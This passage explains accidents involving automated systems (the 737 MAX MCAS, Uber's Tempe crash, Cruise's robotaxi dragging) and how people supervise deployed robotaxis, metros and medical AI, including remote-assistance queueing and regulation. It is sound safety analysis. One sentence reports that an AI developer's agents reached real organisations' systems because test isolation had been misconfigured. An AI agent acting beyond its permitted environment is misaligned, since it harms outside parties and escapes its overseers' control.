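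The crew on the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight had the same sensor fault and managed to stop MCAS. The captain switched off the electric motor that moved the tail, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. The crew then adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight. Three crews faced the same kind of failure and responded in three different ways, none of which matched Boeing's assumption. The safety argument relied on pilots, but nobody had measured their failure rate. A 2002 study by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and industry had already found that no method existed for estimating how likely people were to make errors with a particular design.

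The first change came nine days after the Lion Air crash, when the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual that told pilots to switch off the motor and leave it off. The Ethiopian crew apparently switched it off, but the nose was already too low, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. Flight data suggest the motor was on again about half a minute before impact, when MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

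Boeing then changed the software. Air101 (2019) reports that MCAS would use both sensors and could not operate if they differed by 5.5 degrees or more. It would also operate only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. On both accident flights, the sensors differed by far more than 5.5 degrees. A disagreement between two sensors does not show which one is wrong, but that matters less here because the aircraft can fly without MCAS.

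Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash listed nine contributing factors, including reliance on a single sensor, according to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019). The investigators also criticised the pilots' training, according to DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019). Better training might have helped, but an aircraft that depends on it is still at risk if a crew reacts differently.

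### A test car with its emergency braking suppressed

Uber's test cars drove themselves while an employee in the driver's seat monitored them. Uber had programmed the software to wait one second after detecting an emergency, to avoid violent braking at false alarms. The wait gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when it began. After that second, the car braked if braking at up to 7 m/s² could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact.

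The Volvo cars also had their own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the car detected:

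| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other", then becomes "bicycle" |
| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |
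| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

Each time Uber's software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. The software was also not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber knew that people did this, because it trained its operators to watch for them.

The operator looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and her phone was streaming a television show. She last looked down about six seconds before impact and kept looking down for five seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond, which would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

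Volvo's automatic brakes, which Uber had switched off, might also have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. In an independent reconstruction on a test track, a standard car of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

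Uber's software also limited how quickly braking could build up, which would have reduced the benefit of removing the one-second wait. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking within that limit from 1.2 seconds before impact would have lowered the impact speed only to about 35 mph, or to about 23 mph with the higher limit Uber adopted later.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, as the experiments on inattention had shown. Uber had made the job harder by removing the second employee from each car about five months before the crash. It also rarely reviewed recordings from the cameras facing the operators, although the checks it did make over 11 months found 18 operators breaking its phone rules.

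Uber later changed its radar's frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay active, and it removed the one-second wait. It also changed its software to keep the record of an object's movements and to allow for people crossing the road anywhere. It put a second employee back in each car, installed cameras that alerted operators who looked away for several seconds, and cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph. Because Uber improved both the automatic protection and the human monitoring, its later safety record could not show which mattered more.

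### A robotaxi that pulled over

A driverless robotaxi needs a rule for what to do after a collision. Moving to the side of the road is often sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Engineers call the result a minimal risk condition, the road-vehicle version of a safe state.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary. The engineering consultancy Exponent found that the robotaxi could not have predicted the first collision and had barely slowed when it hit her, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The robotaxi then stopped, but its software classified the crash as a side impact, and it began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath. It dragged her 20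 feet (about 6 metres), severely injuring her, according to Fortune (2024). She survived.

A human driver might also have hit the woman, but one who knew she had just gone under the car would have left it where it was and got out to look. The car had already stopped, so deciding what to do next did not require a split-second reaction. The software instead started the next step of its plan without establishing where she was.

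Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change their software so that they would stay stopped after a crash of this kind. That is safer when someone may be under the car, but stopping in place is not always right. In 2025, a blackout in San Francisco left robotaxis stopped at junctions.

California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise says the regulator's reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Much of the public account comes from Exponent and the law firm Quinn Emanuel, both hired by Cruise. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm represented GM as well as Cruise, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of GM's. The technical sequence may well be accurate, but no independent party chose what to investigate.

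### Sorting the causes

The failures in these cases fall into five groups, and most of the accidents belong to more than one:

| Cause | What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Missing hazard | The designers left out a way in which harm could occur | Therac-25: software errors. Uber: people crossing away from a crosswalk |
| Wrong specification | The machine followed a rule that was itself unsafe | Warsaw: reversers needed load on both legs. 737 MAX: one sensor could activate MCAS repeatedly. Uber: no hard braking just to soften an impact |
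| False environment assumption | Something outside the control logic did not behave as expected | 737 MAX: pilots did not react as assumed. Uber: the operator was not watching |
| Disabled limit | Someone removed protection or switched it off | Therac-25: hardware interlocks. Uber: Volvo's emergency braking |
| Unsafe safe state | The response meant to reduce the danger caused harm | Cruise: pulling over with a person underneath |

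The boundaries between these categories are partly a matter of judgement. The Warsaw accident could also count as a case of a false assumption, namely that an aircraft would land firmly on both landing-gear legs. False assumptions can concern computers as well as people and roads. In July 2026 an AI developer disclosed that its agents had reached real organisations' systems because test environments that were supposed to be isolated had been misconfigured.

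Only the Therac-25 accidents involved ordinary coding errors, which a proof of the program might have exposed. Leveson and Turner called the Therac-25 unusual in this respect, because most computer-related accidents came from omissions and other mistakes in the requirements. The A320's braking logic and MCAS followed their specifications, so either program could have been proved correct against its specification and the aircraft would still have crashed. Uber's and Cruise's cars misidentified what was in front of or beneath them, but then responded according to the companies' rules.

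Each kind of cause needs a different remedy. Better analysis can find missing hazards, though no analyst can show that a list of hazards is complete. A wrong specification needs reviewers who ask whether the rule makes sense, and tests in awkward conditions. The machine can check some assumptions while it runs, as MCAS now does by comparing its sensors. A disabled limit is the easiest cause to recognise, because somebody knows they turned it off. They should have to show that its replacement works at least as well, which Uber could not have done with a single unsupervised operator.

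Human monitoring failed for a different reason in each case. The Therac-25 operator had false information, the Warsaw pilots knew what they needed to do but the aircraft prevented it, and two of the three 737 MAX crews could not work out an effective response in time. Inattention was the main problem only in Tempe. In most of these cases, adding a monitor or making an existing one more attentive would therefore not have been enough without accurate information, sufficient time and a working control.

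### What accident reports leave out

When a built-in limit prevents an accident, there is usually no report. The A320's logic delayed braking at Warsaw, but nobody can count the flights on which it stopped someone from deploying the reversers in the air. Removing a limit because it contributed to one accident could therefore lead to more accidents overall.

Reports also lack the figures needed to calculate a failure rate. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, and 11 Therac-25 machines had treated thousands of patients. Five well-known accidents show that each kind of failure can happen, but not how common it is. Investigators choose cases because the outcome was severe, so the sample leaves out machines that had the same design mistakes but no severe accident.

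Minor incidents do not necessarily show how a system will handle a more serious hazard. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its software driving in the 18 months before the fatal crash in Tempe. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, so these incidents revealed little about whether the test car would brake for a pedestrian.

Near misses can be more informative if someone investigates them. After the Lion Air crew that had stopped MCAS landed safely, the captain told an engineer about the speed and altitude warnings and a warning light. The aircraft took off again with its sensor readings still about 20 degrees apart. Only the crash of that next flight led investigators to study how the earlier crew had survived.

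## Human supervision in systems already deployed

After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in each test car. Waymo's robotaxis now drive with nobody at the wheel, but people still answer questions from the cars, collect the ones that break down and decide when new software is ready. The human work around an automated machine differs in what starts it and how quickly someone must respond:

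| Work | What starts it | Time to respond | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous watching | Nothing, because the person watches all the time | Often seconds | Safety driver in a test car |
| Help on request | A question from the machine | Seconds to minutes | Remote assistant for a robotaxi |
| Emergency recovery | A breakdown, a crash or a call for help | Minutes to hours | Crew that leads passengers out of a stopped train |
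| Review of data and changes | An incident, a schedule or a new software version | Days to months | Engineer who studies near misses |

The vigilance experiments apply mainly to continuous watching. People respond to a prompt when they help on request, recover machines or review data, so they don't have to notice a rare failure unaided. But they can still give a wrong answer, and there may be too few of them when many machines need help at once.

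### Metro control rooms

In a driverless metro, automatic train protection keeps the trains apart regardless of what control room staff do. The controllers add and remove trains, watch the power supply, follow up alarms and talk to passengers who use the intercom. The Copenhagen Metro, which opened without drivers in 2002, needs only a handful of controllers at a time, along with stewards who move around the trains and stations. London's Docklands Light Railway keeps an attendant on every train who can drive it from a console if the automation fails.

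If a train stops in a tunnel, a controller can look inside through cameras, reassure the passengers and try to restart equipment remotely. If that fails, someone has to reach the train and either drive it by hand or lead the passengers out along the track. Controllers must first cut power to the track and hold back other trains. Operators therefore need trained staff near the line as well as in the control room.

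Controllers spend much of their day looking at screens, but if one misses an alarm, the result is usually a longer delay rather than a collision, because the train has already stopped or the protection system is still limiting its speed.

A power cut can stop many trains at once, leaving too few staff to reach them all quickly. This is unpleasant for passengers, but the stranded trains do not block ambulances. Operators can also prepare for it because they know how many trains are running and where they could stop.

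### Warehouses, mines and farms

Many warehouses avoid the need for supervision by keeping people away from the robots. In some Amazon warehouses, flat robots carry shelves across a fenced floor to workers at its edge. When an item falls or a robot breaks down, a worker goes in wearing a vest that the robots detect electronically, so that they slow down or keep away. People's remaining work inside the fence is mostly recovery and maintenance, as it was for many of the workers in Layne's study of robot deaths.

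Mines are too large to fence in the same way. Rio Tinto's driverless haul trucks in the Pilbara region of Western Australia report to an operations centre in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. Controllers there manage the traffic and deal with exceptions, while staff at the mine handle problems that need someone on site. On farms, John Deere's autonomous tractors stop when their cameras detect an obstacle and alert the farmer, who can look at the pictures and decide what to do.

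These machines can usually stop and wait without harming anyone outside the site. The owner loses some production when they stop, so the owner has a reason to employ enough people to restart them. When a robotaxi stops in a junction, other people bear much of the harm.

### What robotaxi companies disclose

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how people remotely support their automated vehicles. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its remote staff can give information or advice but cannot steer, brake or accelerate. Under its safety requirements, a lorry should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway, if nobody answers.

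Waymo's reply to Markey describes a similar arrangement, in which remote assistants do not watch particular cars. When a car sends a request, software assigns it to an assistant certified for that kind of request, who typically spends a few seconds on it and then returns to the pool. Some requests are only about whether the car is clean or occupied, while others are for a path around an obstacle. Waymo says the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers.

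Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. Together, the agents work about 11,800 hours a week (70 × 168), while the cars make more than 400,000 trips. Even if every agent were always busy, this would allow less than two minutes of attention per trip.

The figures therefore support Waymo's claim that nobody continuously watches each car. They do not show how much the cars depend on help, because a few seconds of advice could decide whether a trip continues. Outsiders would need to know how often agents intervene, and what happens when they don't, to judge how dependent the cars are.

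*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says all seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Waymo called the figures trade secrets, and May Mobility said they could mislead because they would not be comparable between companies. May Mobility's objection has some merit, since a question about a dirty seat matters less than one about crossing a junction. But companies could report each type of question separately, along with how often the answer changed what the vehicle did and how long the vehicle waited. Waymo says it already records requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing.

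Some companies also let remote staff move a vehicle directly. Tesla's staff may do so as a last resort once the car has slowed to 2 mph or less, and the software then limits them to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car at 2 mph from a fast road onto the shoulder, but said in February that it had used the tool only in training. These speed limits protect against mistakes by remote staff, as the morphine pump's limits protect against the patient's mistakes.

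Markey's report emphasizes latency, the time a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote assistant. The companies' average figures ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and the report cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Latency matters much less when the assistant only gives advice, provided the car continues to avoid collisions by itself. Latency excludes the time a request waits for a free agent, which can be hundreds of times longer.

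### A wrong answer about a school bus

Remote assistants can also make a car less safe. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop on a road like this one. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

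The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, who answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did, so the incident does not show that the robotaxi was worse than the drivers around it. The NTSB account is preliminary and does not include a reason for the assistant's mistake.

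Companies told Markey that their vehicles can reject dangerous advice. A car can check a suggested path against its sensor data and reject a path that would hit a cyclist. In Austin, however, the software had requested a fact that it had not determined itself, so it may have had little basis for rejecting the answer. The car was already in a safe state, and one mistaken answer from a person was enough to make it leave that state.

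Designers could require stronger evidence to leave a safe state than to enter one. For example, a second agent might have to confirm that a bus is not loading children, or the car might have to wait until its own sensors no longer detect a stop arm. Either rule would sometimes leave a car waiting behind a bus that had merely parked. Two agents could also make the same mistake if both saw the same unclear picture.

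Better remote assistance would not solve the whole problem. Austin's school district had reported several other cases of Waymo cars passing stopped buses. A month before this incident, Waymo had announced a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator in a filing that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant and wait for the reply before proceeding.

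Waymo's cars had little trouble when the first traffic signals failed around noon. At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning some of them to the depot because its own buildings were losing power. By about 5 pm, the cars' requests for confirmation were well above their usual level and agents were taking longer to answer, so some cars stayed stopped at junctions where the signals were out. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

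Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car could not proceed without outside help. The figure in the filing is for stops, and many cars must have stopped more than once, although SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, describes it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. Some stops had other causes, such as congestion. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself.

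People had to retrieve the remaining cars. SFCTA counts at least 63 manual retrievals. In KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), the company says its roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and first responders moved two more.

Besides slowing traffic, at least three of the stalled cars hindered emergency services, according to SFCTA. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually phoned the company's chief executive and asked him to get the cars off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

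Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) points out that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day. This is good evidence that the software could usually handle a dark junction, but it does not show how many of those crossings needed an agent's confirmation.

The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo's staff told a city hearing in March 2026 why the company had not stopped the service sooner. Its protocol was to let passengers finish their journeys, and the electricity company's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Phil Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software. That fairly describes the late suspension, but the cars' design also contributed to the problem. The software apparently worked as intended, but engineers had chosen to make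 the cars wait for confirmation.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and says they worked well in smaller outages. They depended on enough agents being free to answer, which became less safe to assume as the fleet grew.

### Why a normal staffing level was not enough

Remote assistance needs few staff as long as cars ask for help at different times. Suppose that 800 cars each send one request an hour, and that an agent takes 30 seconds to answer. These figures are invented, because Waymo keeps its own confidential. About 13 requests arrive in an average minute, and ten agents can answer 20. By chance, more than 20 arrive in about one minute in 30, but the agents soon catch up. A standard queueing formula gives an average wait of less than two seconds.

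Now suppose a blackout makes each car request confirmation after every ten minutes of driving. With all 800 cars moving, 80 requests arrive each minute, four times as many as the agents can answer. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue stops growing once most of the cars are in it.

The agents still release 20 cars a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 800/20 = 40 minutes. It spends ten of those minutes driving and half a minute being helped, which leaves:

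wait = 40 − 10 − 0.5 = 29.5 minutes

At any moment, about 590 of the 800 cars are waiting. Requests for help are six times as frequent as before, but the wait is about a thousand times as long.

Doubling the staff to 20 would reduce the wait to 9.5 minutes, which is still far too long for a car in the middle of a junction. The company would need nearly 40 agents to keep up. Reducing requests is more effective. If each car requested help at only one in six of these junctions, the original ten agents could keep up.

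A ratio of cars to agents is adequate only if the cars need help independently. A blackout affects all of them at once, as the failure of a shared power supply affects two sensors. A blackout also makes firefighters and passengers call for help, and it can disrupt the company's own buildings, as it did that afternoon.

A real street is harder to clear than this queue. Smith noticed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so agents might have to free particular cars first. Answering requests in the order they arrive could waste time on a car that another car is still blocking.

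The danger also depends on where the cars wait. Companies told Markey that a vehicle that loses its connection can find a place to pull over without help. A car with a working connection is in much the same position if its request goes unanswered for several minutes, so it could do the same. Pulling over would be less useful once traffic had filled the junction, which is a reason to move the car early.

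### What Waymo changed

Waymo's main changes reduce the number of requests. Its staff can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more information about why the signals are dark and lets them proceed with fewer confirmations. A sudden rise in requests about failed signals also triggers an internal alert, so managers can respond sooner. The company told the March hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training, improved how it brings in extra people, and set up a way to handle the most urgent problems first.

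These changes address the cause of the queue during the blackout. They may help less in an earthquake or a flood, when cars would need help with different problems and the phone network might also fail. Zoox, another robotaxi company, told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer cars available if necessary. Such a limit, like a lift's overspeed governor, could work whatever caused the surge in requests. It would have to act before the queue formed, because cars already on the street still need somewhere to go.

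Outsiders have little information for judging the changes. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first refused to give the number of stops, citing trade secrets. The company disclosed it three weeks later. At the March hearing, its representatives would not say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or when the company would have more staff for emergencies. The state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, has since asked for more detail. A letter from the commission (CPUC, 2026) records that Waymo supplied further information in May on how it protects riders during disruptions.

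### What the law requires of supervisors

Legislators have taken different approaches to supervision. Some rules specify what a person must be able to do while the machine runs, and others require the manufacturer to keep checking its safety:

| Rule | Covers | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation, Annex III, section 3.2.4 | Autonomous mobile machinery | A supervisor can receive information and stop the machine remotely | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
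| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | People can oversee the system effectively while it is in use | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Draft UN regulation on automated driving | Road vehicles | The manufacturer provides a safety case and monitors vehicles in service | Final vote scheduled for June 2026 |
| US plans for pre-approved changes | Medical devices | The manufacturer makes later changes by an agreed procedure | In use |

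The Machinery Regulation comes closest to describing a remote supervisor's job. The machine must send the supervisor enough information for a complete and accurate view of its operation, and must warn the supervisor when a dangerous situation needs intervention. The supervisor can stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position. The machine must allow these actions only when the supervisor can see the area, directly or through cameras, and the protective devices are working.

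This arrangement is better than telling someone to pay attention because the machine has to raise the alarm and the supervisor can't start it with its protection switched off. But the manufacturer still has to foresee which situations deserve a warning. The regulation also does not specify how many machines one person may supervise, so a company could comply on an ordinary day and still be overwhelmed when many machines stop together.

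Article 14 of the AI Act applies more broadly, to high-risk systems such as those that help employers choose job applicants. Oversight must suit the system's risks, its degree of autonomy and the way people use it. The provider can build oversight measures into the system before selling it, identify measures for the organisation using it to carry out, or do both.

A built-in measure still involves a person, because its purpose is to make human oversight effective. Examples include a display that explains the system's limitations and a control that brings the system to a safe stop. The article requires that overseers be able to interpret the output, override it and interrupt the system, but not that someone watch every decision as it happens.

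Under the article, overseers should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Awareness alone may do little, just as urging Mackworth's observers to pay attention did little.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, reports that the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The act leaves road vehicles largely to separate vehicle legislation, so Article 14 does not directly govern a robotaxi's remote assistants.

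The UN regulation on automated lane keeping, adopted in 2020, still requires a driver who can take over on request. In January 2026, a UN working group approved a broader draft regulation for automated driving and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a final vote in June. The draft requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, present a safety case, and monitor and report on their vehicles after they enter service. These reports could reveal patterns that no individual remote assistant would notice.

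The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. Missy Cummings, an engineer at George Mason University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the San Francisco blackout showed a need to regulate it. Senator Edward J. Markey's office (2026) announced that he was preparing a bill with rules on the location and qualifications of remote staff, latency, and reporting.

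Of these, reporting seems the most useful. Rules on location and latency would probably have made little difference in either city, since the agent in the Austin case worked in Michigan and the delays in San Francisco came from the queue. A limit on how long a vehicle may block traffic while it waits for help would address the blackout more directly. A 2024 California law partly addresses the problem by requiring operators, since July 2026, to let first responders reach a human within 30 seconds, but this helps only if the person who answers can get the car moved.

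### Reviewing changes to the software

People also supervise deployed machines by studying their records and deciding what to change. Waymo told Markey that it logs every exchange between an agent and a car, and Tesla told him that it audits a selection of remote sessions each week. These reviews can reveal failures that nobody noticed at the time. The resulting changes also create a new risk, because a faulty update can reach thousands of machines at once.

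The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices agree some updates in advance. Congress authorised these "predetermined change control plans" in December 2022, and in December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance on them for software that uses AI. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them;
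- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

A company might plan to retrain a program that finds tumours in scans, using images from newer scanners. In the protocol, the company would state how it will choose the data, which separate test set it will use, and how accurate the new version must be. If the FDA authorises the plan and the new version meets that standard, the company can release it without another application. A change outside the plan, such as using the program for a different disease, may need new authorisation.

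The AI Act has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn after sale. A change that the provider specified at the original assessment does not by itself require a new assessment. In both cases, reviewers verify the update process once, at design time, and the manufacturer then applies it repeatedly. This verification is limited by the quality of the tests the reviewers approved.

Change control also has to cover changes outside the software, such as a growing fleet. In San Francisco, a confirmation procedure that suited a small fleet failed in a larger one. A company that reviews only new code could miss this kind of problem, because each added car runs software that engineers have already approved.
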